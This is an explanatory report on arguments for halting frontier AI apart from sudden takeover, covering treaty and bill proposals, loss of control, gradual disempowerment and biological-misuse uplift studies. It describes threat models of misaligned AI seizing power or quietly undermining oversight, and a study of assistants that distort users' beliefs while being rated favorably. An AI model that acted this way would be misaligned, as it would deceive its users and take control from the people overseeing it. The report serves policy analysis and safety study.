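# Reasons for halting frontier AI that do not depend on sudden takeover

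## What a halt is and what it means to reject sudden takeover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. As of late 2026, the leading systems, including OpenAI's Astra, released that September, work as agents and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

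Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to stop frontier AI development, temporarily or permanently. The best-known argument for a halt rests on the fear that an AI system with the wrong goals will suddenly take power from people. Many people find that scenario far-fetched but still want a halt. Whether they can justify one depends on which part of the scenario they reject and what they want to stop.

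In this report, a halt is any binding stop on building or using some class of AI. It may be temporary (a pause or moratorium) or open-ended (a prohibition). A company's promise to slow down does not count, because the company can drop it. A licensing scheme counts only if the regulator never grants a licence. A temporary halt also needs an exit condition, which is what must be true before the authorities lift it.

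### Four kinds of halt

A cap on training limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run is a rough proxy for how capable the finished model will be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. A cap is appealing because inspectors can count chips, but it restricts capability less as algorithms improve. On the estimate the drafters use, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that rate held for five years, a run at the cap would match one that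 takes about 240 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

A capability ban prohibits AI systems that can do certain things, however they were built. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled such a bill in September 2026, as Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but the bill sets a lower bar. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains,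 and also systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A capability ban directly targets the abilities people fear, but it can take effect too late because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability.

A halt can target data center construction. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill in March 2026 that would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes an AI safety law, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post on the bill. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders objected to a few billionaires making decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy. People can share that objection without believing that AI will go rogue.

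Finally, a ban on a use forbids people from using a model in a certain way without restricting the model itself. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a panel of experts, describes "red lines" that regulators can draw by capability, impact or type of use, and notes that these are hard to agree on and to enforce.

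These instruments address different harms, so anyone giving a reason for a halt has to say which kind of halt it supports. A cap on training does not help a clerk whose employer replaces her with a model already on sale. A construction freeze leaves every existing data center running, and a ban on one use does little once a thief has copied the model.

### Sudden takeover, taken apart

Sudden takeover is a scenario in which a misaligned AI gains capability fast and seizes control before people can respond. It happens only if three claims are all true. The first is about speed (capability rises fast), the second about goals (the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues ends that its developers, its users or society did not intend) and the third about power (the AI tries to take control and succeeds). Someone who gives each claim even odds, assuming the previous ones are true, would give the scenario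 one chance in eight. A person can reject sudden takeover by rejecting any one of these claims, and what they should still worry about depends a great deal on which one they reject.

In *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's view, Bensinger, Howe and colleagues (2025) expect a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage over humanity very quickly. But one defender of MIRI's position argued in the discussion beneath the essay that a slower process would not help much. The defender compared the situation to a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. Even if the dragon takes a decade to mature instead of a day, its keepers must handle the adult correctly on the first attempt, having practised only on an animal too small to hurt them. A critic replied that this shows only that handling the young dragon differs from handling the adult, and that the two may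 still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Neither analogy settles whether slowness would help, but the exchange shows that a person can drop the claim about speed and still fear a takeover. AI Impacts, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, likewise distinguishes a rapid route to AI control of the future from one in which badly motivated systems gradually gain power and resources.

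Others accept that AI could advance quickly but doubt that misalignment is the whole problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes seriously the prospect of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, but rejects the common view that the outcome would then depend entirely on alignment, the task of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Someone would still control an aligned superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues, who also fear misalignment, estimate that this might be between one and ten people.

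The remaining claim is about power. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, lists as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Someone could think it would fail and still expect the attempt to do terrible damage.

Loss of control is a broader idea than sudden takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. The definition does not mention speed, and the report says that scenarios differ in how quickly they unfold. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system works to undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence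 for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions as reasons people might hand those decisions over.

The distinction between active and passive is separate from the one between fast and slow, since a hostile system might spend ten years gathering influence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an "accumulative" path that combines slow and fast, with threats and vulnerabilities building up gradually until some trigger causes a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set and achieve goals, and on that definition people can lose control without any machine gaining it.

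*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, considers loss of control more likely to emerge gradually than instantaneously. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that the foundational literature treated loss of control mainly as a threshold event, while newer work allows it to build up through drift, dependency and the displacement of people from the systems that govern collective life. These are judgments, since there is no series of past cases from which to estimate likelihood. There is also less evidence to cite on slow, passive loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* restricts its main discussion to active scenarios, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* leaves out cases without power-seeking, though it accepts that they are possible.

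### The argument a halt needs

Rejecting sudden takeover does not supply a reason to halt anything. For that, whatever the harm, an argument has to establish five things:

1. The harm is likely if there is no halt.
2. The harm is grave.
3. This particular halt would prevent it.
4. No cheaper measure would do so.
5. The halt costs less than the harm.

Advocates tend to spend most of their effort on the top of the list. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) analyze the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an engineer would analyze a safety case. They find four claims supporting the conclusion that building superintelligence with current techniques leads to catastrophe: such AI is achievable, it would be misaligned, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would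 be final. A decision to sign a treaty needs two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. In their view, the book argues for these two far less fully. They also observe that its framing leaves out catastrophes involving weaker systems, such as deliberate misuse or the erosion of institutions.

The fourth step is stricter than it needs to be, because a cheaper measure rarely prevents either all of a harm or none of it. A little algebra helps. Let *H* be the size of the harm, *q* its probability under the best milder measure and *r* its probability under a halt. The halt is the better choice when

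(*q* − *r*) × *H* > extra cost of the halt over the milder measure.

Suppose, for illustration, that a harm has a 10 percent chance of happening if governments do nothing, 4 percent under strict licensing and 2 percent under a halt. A halt then lowers the risk by eight percentage points compared with doing nothing, but by only two compared with licensing, and those two points have to justify everything a halt sacrifices beyond what licensing does. They probably do if the harm is human extinction, but perhaps not if it is a bad decade for employment. Giving up the extinction scenario therefore makes the fourth step much harder, because the harm may no longer be large enough for a small reduction in risk to justify a halt, and advocates have to compare a halt carefully with milder measures.

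People can agree that AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and still disagree about a halt, because they differ over how much milder measures would achieve. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments halt. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 percent, and wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" response of many measures that each help a bit. He grants that someone could coherently put the risk of ruin at 10 percent and think only a global moratorium would lower it, but says he knows nobody who holds that view.

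### Telling needed premises from held ones

People who propose a halt usually believe more than their argument requires. A needed premise is a claim the argument for a given halt fails without. A held premise is one they believe but the argument doesn't need. Three tests help to tell them apart.

The operative clauses of a text are the parts that forbid something. A clause that forbids training above a certain number of FLOP applies in the same way whether the resulting model would obey its developers or turn against them. The Sanders-Casar bill is different because half of its definition of superintelligence refers to a capacity to disempower humanity, so the fear of takeover is part of the bill's text.

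A halt's exit condition also has to fit the reason for halting. A halt that ends only when researchers have solved alignment fits a worry about alignment but is a poor fit for a worry about wages, because it could end while the wage problem was as bad as ever or continue long after governments had dealt with it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Requiring public buy-in would make sense even to someone with no concern about misalignment.

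The last test is to delete the premise and check whether the argument still completes all five steps and supports the same halt, rather than a milder measure. This test is the most informative and the most open to dispute. Clara Collier, who wrote a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, conceded in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she had overstated how explosive a growth in capability the book assumes. She maintained that its core premise does require a radical discontinuity between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. In the discussion of *The Problem*, a critic said that a three-year period with roughly human-level AI would make takeover look about three times less likely, while a defender doubted that such a period would change the conclusion. Even for the best-known argument in the field, close readers disagree about whether it needs speed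 as a premise.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues say that misalignment and takeover are the main motives for their treaty, but add that "others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment". The operative clauses support this, because the cap on training applies regardless of a model's goals. The conditions they suggest for ending the halt only partly concern alignment. These include a strong record of solving alignment problems and firm controls on misuse, while unemployment and concentration of power are listed as things world leaders "may also wish" to address.

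If only the claim about speed is removed, the case survives fairly well, since a slow extinction is still extinction, though the insistence on halting now gets weaker. Removing misalignment also removes most of the fourth step. The draft says humanity would probably survive the other harms it lists. It calls a halt the only acceptable answer to misalignment but merely an effective tool against the rest, and it concedes that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technology. Its one reply to less drastic plans that doesn't depend on misalignment is that some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may be impossible to defend against at any reasonable cost. That is a serious point, but it would have to justify by itself a halt that might last for decades. People who are unworried by misalignment may well support this treaty, but the draft gives them little reason to prefer it to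 something milder.

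## Gradual loss of human influence as a reason to halt

Even someone who expects no sudden leap in capability and no scheming AI can worry that people will lose all say over their own future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of this worry. It describes companies, governments and ordinary users handing one job after another to AI because the AI does it better or more cheaply. Nobody plots anything and each decision looks sensible at the time, but eventually the economy, the culture and the state run without people and stop serving them. Kulveit and his co-authors think this could be permanent and could end in extinction. A risk that grave would justify very drastic measures, though they do not ask for a halt.

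### Why institutions serve people

Governments, economies and cultures mostly give people at least a tolerable share of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues trace this to two causes. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, so an institution that treats them badly enough damages itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a country without it. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that it is the main reason civilization serves human interests at all.

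People influence the economy through their work and spending. In the United States, labor's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make those things. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, but AI may be able to do nearly all cognitive work. If it does, wages would disappear, and most people would lose their power as customers. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would speed up the change even before the machines arrived.

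The state depends on people for more than money. A government can't antagonize its army too much, because soldiers can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Police officers can refuse an order, and officials can use discretion in applying harsh rules. If AI takes over these jobs, those checks disappear, and better surveillance makes protest easier to predict and break up.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always depended on people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave 80,000 Hours the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he said rejected violence and sex. Once AI systems can write, spread and consume ideas among themselves, an idea that harms people can survive without human followers.

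These domains can restrain each other, as when the state regulates companies and voters hold the state in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. A company that saves money by replacing its staff can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising, and looser rules then let it replace more people. The tobacco industry used its wealth to lobby and advertise for decades. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, those people depend on it for their income.

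### A state that lives on AI revenue

A hypothetical country shows how the incentives change. It taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent. Before automation, its economy produces 100 units of income, split 60 to 40 between wages and profits. After automation, it produces 200, nearly all of it as profits from AI. Officials then propose diverting land and electricity from towns to data centers, which would halve wages and raise profits by 5 percent.

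| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Profits | 40 | 190 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 3 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 38 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 41 |
| Effect of the proposal on revenue | −8.6 | +0.4 |

Before automation, the proposal would cost the government a third of its revenue, so the finance ministry would fight it even if nobody there cared about the towns. After automation, the proposal makes a small profit, so a government no crueler than before has lost one of its strongest reasons to reject it.

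With 41 units coming in, the government can afford generous payments to everyone, and people might live better than they do now. But citizens would receive money from the government instead of paying taxes to it, so the power to withhold money would pass from them to the government. Duvenaud expects that people living on a state benefit would become something like full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by winning their group a larger payment. Politics would become unstable, and he thinks governments would respond by finding a way to disempower their citizens. Governments would meanwhile depend on the AI companies for tax revenue.

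The example is optimistic in assuming that the state can collect the tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which considers Britain's options, finds that ordinary corporate tax would capture almost none of the surplus, because companies would pay it out as deductible fees for licensing the AI. A tax on robots would also miss it. Only a levy on AI revenue, or a tax withheld as the money goes abroad, would reach it. A government that legislated too late could have neither taxpayers nor AI revenue.

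The closest real precedent is the rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil instead of from its citizens' work. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Oman share the oil money fairly widely but share hardly any political power. These countries fit what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive. None of these countries fully tests the theory, since even an oil state needs people to staff its hospitals and its army.

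### Why obedient AI would not prevent it

An AI can do exactly what its user wants and still contribute to an outcome that no user wants. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its creators know it is junk, but any creator who switches to long educational videos loses their audience. Giving each of them a perfectly loyal AI doesn't change what the market rewards. In the tax example, too, the ministry's AI and the companies' AIs could all be serving their users faithfully.

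*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulates a small version of the problem. An assistant helps one user in a simple grid world while a bystander pursues a separate task. When a capable assistant inferred and pursued the user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96 percent of the generated settings. When it instead tried to maximize the user's power to act, the bystander lost power in 27 percent. A grid world is much simpler than a society, but the harm occurred without anyone telling the assistant to cause it. The difference between the two results also suggests that developers could avoid some of the harm by choosing a better objective.

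Gradual loss of influence could lead to extinction if people can no longer afford what they need to survive. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop producing things that only humans need. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "absolute disempowerment" for this situation, in which people struggle to feed themselves while the economy booms by the usual measures. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal and unusually high estimate is a chance of about 50 percent that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline scenario even if developers solve alignment, and doubts that people would survive it for long.

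*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic means of restoring it. Many powerless groups have won power in the past, often by striking, refusing to fight or refusing to pay. Those methods worked because somebody needed their labor, military service or money. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, automation takes away people's influence and their usual means of recovering it at the same time.

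### Would people let it happen?

People who lose their wages still have their property. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that if AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud countered that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This example is a good warning to people who own the wrong assets, but it applies less to someone with an index fund, because shareholders already own large parts of the companies building AI.

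A more serious weakness of ownership is that most people own very little. Davidson accepts this and expects a small number of capital owners, executives and officials to end up with most of the power, which is a separate danger. People would still have their political rights, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers a similar worry by noting that they can vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But property and votes protect people only if the state honors them, and in the tax example the state has less and less reason to do so.

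Davidson also finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the AI companies would lose control if they had truthful, superintelligent assistants warning them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that such advice is the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it on two grounds. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. Governments might also keep fully loyal AI for themselves and leave everyone else with a restricted version that refuses to help organize an effective protest.

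*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people want honest advice. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Some users sent romantic messages that the AI had written word for word, and a few later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Severe risks were rare, and the most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favorably than average, so a company that trains its AI to please people may be training it to mislead them. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, those with moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who was sending feedback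 could explain that.

Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who both worked on this study, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study is the closest thing so far to an empirical test of that paper's ideas, but it tests them only indirectly. A person who lets a chatbot write their love letters has not lost any influence over the economy or the government, and Sharma and colleagues describe the 2025 paper's scenario as a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment than the one they measured.

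*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) approaches the same question mathematically. It defines a person's disempowerment at time *t* as

*D*(*t*) = *V*(alone) − *V*(advised, *t*).

Here *V*(alone) is what the person could have attained with no adviser, and *V*(advised, *t*) is what they can expect at time *t* after acting on its advice, both measured by the person's original goals. A benevolent adviser offsets some of the loss. But as its influence grows, the person can secure less by their own choices, even though their goals have stayed the same. Good advice might therefore leave someone better off but more helpless if the advice ever stopped being good. In the model, a limit imposed from outside can contain this part of the loss, which supports regulating AI advisers but does not obviously support banning them.

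The argument also relies heavily on competition. Kulveit and colleagues say that anyone who resists the pressure to hand over decisions will eventually lose their place to someone who doesn't. Davidson questions how strong that pressure is. He thinks the countries and companies that lead in AI should be able to cooperate, because there are only a few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and the people in charge badly want to stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues' paper doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is, which seems to me its biggest gap.

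Jedlička (2026), a sociologist, makes a related complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* In the scenario of Kulveit and his co-authors, every feedback loop makes things worse, and society slides toward catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Real societies have strikes, backlashes and political movements. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, some of it set off just by the expectation of more powerful systems. That makes such an unopposed slide less likely, though conflict can end badly too. Resistance also works best while the people resisting are still useful.

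They may also have less time than the word "gradual" implies. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how companies choose between people and machines. The human share can shrink smoothly as AI improves when companies employ both. But if an industry has already split into all-human and all-machine companies, the human ones can vanish at once when machine production becomes cheaper. An economy could go through the first process and then the second, with unemployment rising slowly and then suddenly.

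Davidson tries to build the most convincing version of the scenario he can. In it, about 20 leading companies build AI that doesn't seek power but serves people imperfectly. People adopt ideologies that excuse what is happening, and they buy AI that plays down the danger. Eventually people can compete only by using superintelligent AI, which diverts more than 99 percent of what it produces to its own ends. He finds this coherent but unlikely, partly because companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on fixing the imperfect alignment. If alignment is solved, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. So for someone who has rejected misalignment as a concern, the case that most people will lose influence is much stronger than the case that everyone will.

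Some people think a peaceful loss of power would be fine. The aristocracy's decline left most other people better off, and many aristocrats still lived comfortably. AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and humans could keep trading with them. Davidson adds that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a wiser, aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich, but would still consider it an enormous loss if humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own ends. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about whether comfort would last, because the aristocrats lived under laws that other humans also needed.

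### From the diagnosis to a halt

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the gradual loss of human influence. They recommend measuring that influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue progressively. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and basic research into keeping a whole civilization aligned with its members. They do not propose a halt. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more economic value a limit sacrifices, the harder companies and countries will try to get around it.

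One of them, Krueger, has since gone further. His 2026 essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and says that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he has suggested that the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. But Krueger fears both a sudden and a gradual takeover, and his essay cites both, so it doesn't show that the gradual route alone would justify a ban.

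Michael Dickens argues in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* that a pause would give people time to deal with gradual disempowerment and everything else that could go wrong after alignment. He complains that researchers who study these problems rarely consider a pause. His case depends on there being many such problems. He concedes that if AI-enabled totalitarianism were the only problem, working on it directly might be better than campaigning for a pause, and the same could be true of gradual disempowerment.

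This harm justifies a halt by itself only if several more things are true, the most basic being that the danger comes from AI that doesn't exist yet. Disempowerment happens when people adopt AI, so a cap on training would come too late if today's systems could already replace most workers and officials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly places much of the risk management after development, in how society integrates AI and whether people's needs are met. A cap looks more useful if replacing nearly everyone requires much more capable AI, which is plausible but not certain.

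The halt would also have to bind every serious competitor, since a country that stopped alone would face the same disadvantage as one that taxed AI alone. A halt would be easier to verify than limits on how AI is used, because chips are much easier to count than the decisions that managers hand to an AI.

The case for a halt also requires that milder measures would fail. In *AI Is Not Inevitable*, Krueger calls his proposal common sense if you believe the risk is real "and see no better alternative". The lack of a plan today doesn't show that no better alternative exists. Davidson sketches one, in which the state gives everyone a share of the money from AI taxes, requires them to invest it and lets them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the government's goodwill each year. A government could still take the money back, but neither Davidson nor his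 opponents have shown how likely that is.

The case for a halt also depends on how much benefit it would give up. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes preventing the development of superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. A halt would give up fairly little if those other kinds can deliver most of the benefits, but a great deal if curing major diseases requires the systems it would forbid.

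Finally, solving alignment can't be the condition for ending a halt, since the argument is that alignment isn't enough. Regulators might wait for evidence that people's influence was secure, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may be lost too subtly for anyone to notice in time, and that the concept still needs a clear formal definition. If institutions treat people well only because they need them, research can't bring that need back, and the halt would have to be permanent. But if good laws and widely shared ownership can also make institutions treat people well, a halt gives time to put them in place, and its length depends more on legislation than on research.

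## Biological weapons and other misuse as a reason to halt

Unlike gradual disempowerment, misuse involves someone who intends harm, and the AI helps because that person asked it to. Most of the debate is about biology, because a contagious disease is one of the few weapons a handful of people could use to kill millions.

People who want to kill on a large scale have lacked expert advice, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows. The cult had money and trained scientists, and it made the nerve gas that killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. A patient expert adviser, available at any hour, might have changed that outcome.

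The risk of a biological attack depends heavily on how many people could carry one out. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they knew how. If 30,000 people have the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.03, so there are probably none. If AI extends the skill to 30 million people, the expected number is 30. This estimate is crude, because the wish and the skill may not be independent and many attempts would fail, but it illustrates the concern that each more capable model widens the group able to try.

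Defenses against biological weapons may not keep up with attacks. An attacker has to succeed only once, and a contagious germ then spreads by itself. Defenders have to detect the germ, then develop, manufacture and administer a vaccine. COVID-19 vaccines arrived in under a year, a record, but by then the disease had killed well over a million people.

The misuse argument does not require a misaligned AI, because a model that faithfully serves any user is more dangerous here than one that refuses or botches the job. It does not require superintelligence or a sudden leap in capability either. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced the Sanders-Casar bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office warned that AI could help develop weapons that kill tens of millions, and also raised fears about machines escaping control.

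### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The easiest way to look for it is to give a model expert questions. According to the AI evaluator METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A score like that shows that the model knows a lot, but not that an untrained person could act on its answers.

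In planning exercises, people write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects studies of this kind (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams in which access to a chatbot made no significant difference. A later trial of two Anthropic models found an uplift ratio of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.

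How much an AI model appears to help with misuse can depend on what it is compared with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices spent five hours planning the reconstruction of a pandemic virus, some with the new model Beam and others with Kimi K3, a model already in use. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result. It also measured only what Beam added beyond an existing model. That comparison is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, but if every developer compares its model with the previous one, each can find only a small increase in the help novices get while the total increase becomes large.

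In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to weapons. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted without AI, though this comparison favors the novices because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

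Making a virus takes practical skill as well as correct answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far of whether AI helps novices with such work, run by the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

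This null result is weak because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent) and had more people reach each of 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably didn't turn novices into virologists, though they may have helped quite a bit. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot.

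Some people took the trial as confirmation that "tacit knowledge", the know-how that comes only from doing the work, protects the public. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found another explanation for part of the result. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, and 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21 percent in the lab work that followed. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the rate may have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

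Others doubt that the need for tacit knowledge was ever much protection against biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. He made an explosive, not a living virus, so the case is suggestive at best. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest kind of biological misuse takes only basic skills. Machines might also supply some of the skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments, although people built it, stocked it and stepped in when equipment failed.

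Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The best laboratory evidence so far is about them, but they were the furthest from being dangerous to begin with. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI, since they can ask sharper questions and recognize a wrong answer. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial urges colleagues to start piloting studies of experts.

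### What the developers report

Anthropic defines two levels of biological danger. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, places the model past CB-1 but short of CB-2, with some uncertainty about the second judgment. OpenAI took a similar position in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution, and added safeguards.

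Anthropic also concluded in November that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, after asking teams of experts to work through demanding scenarios with it. In results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature but poor at judging which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have met the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he also objects that Anthropic narrowed the definition of CB-2 to replacing scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help produce a new weapon.

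According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found in tests that models were getting better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a complete piece of DNA from start to finish.

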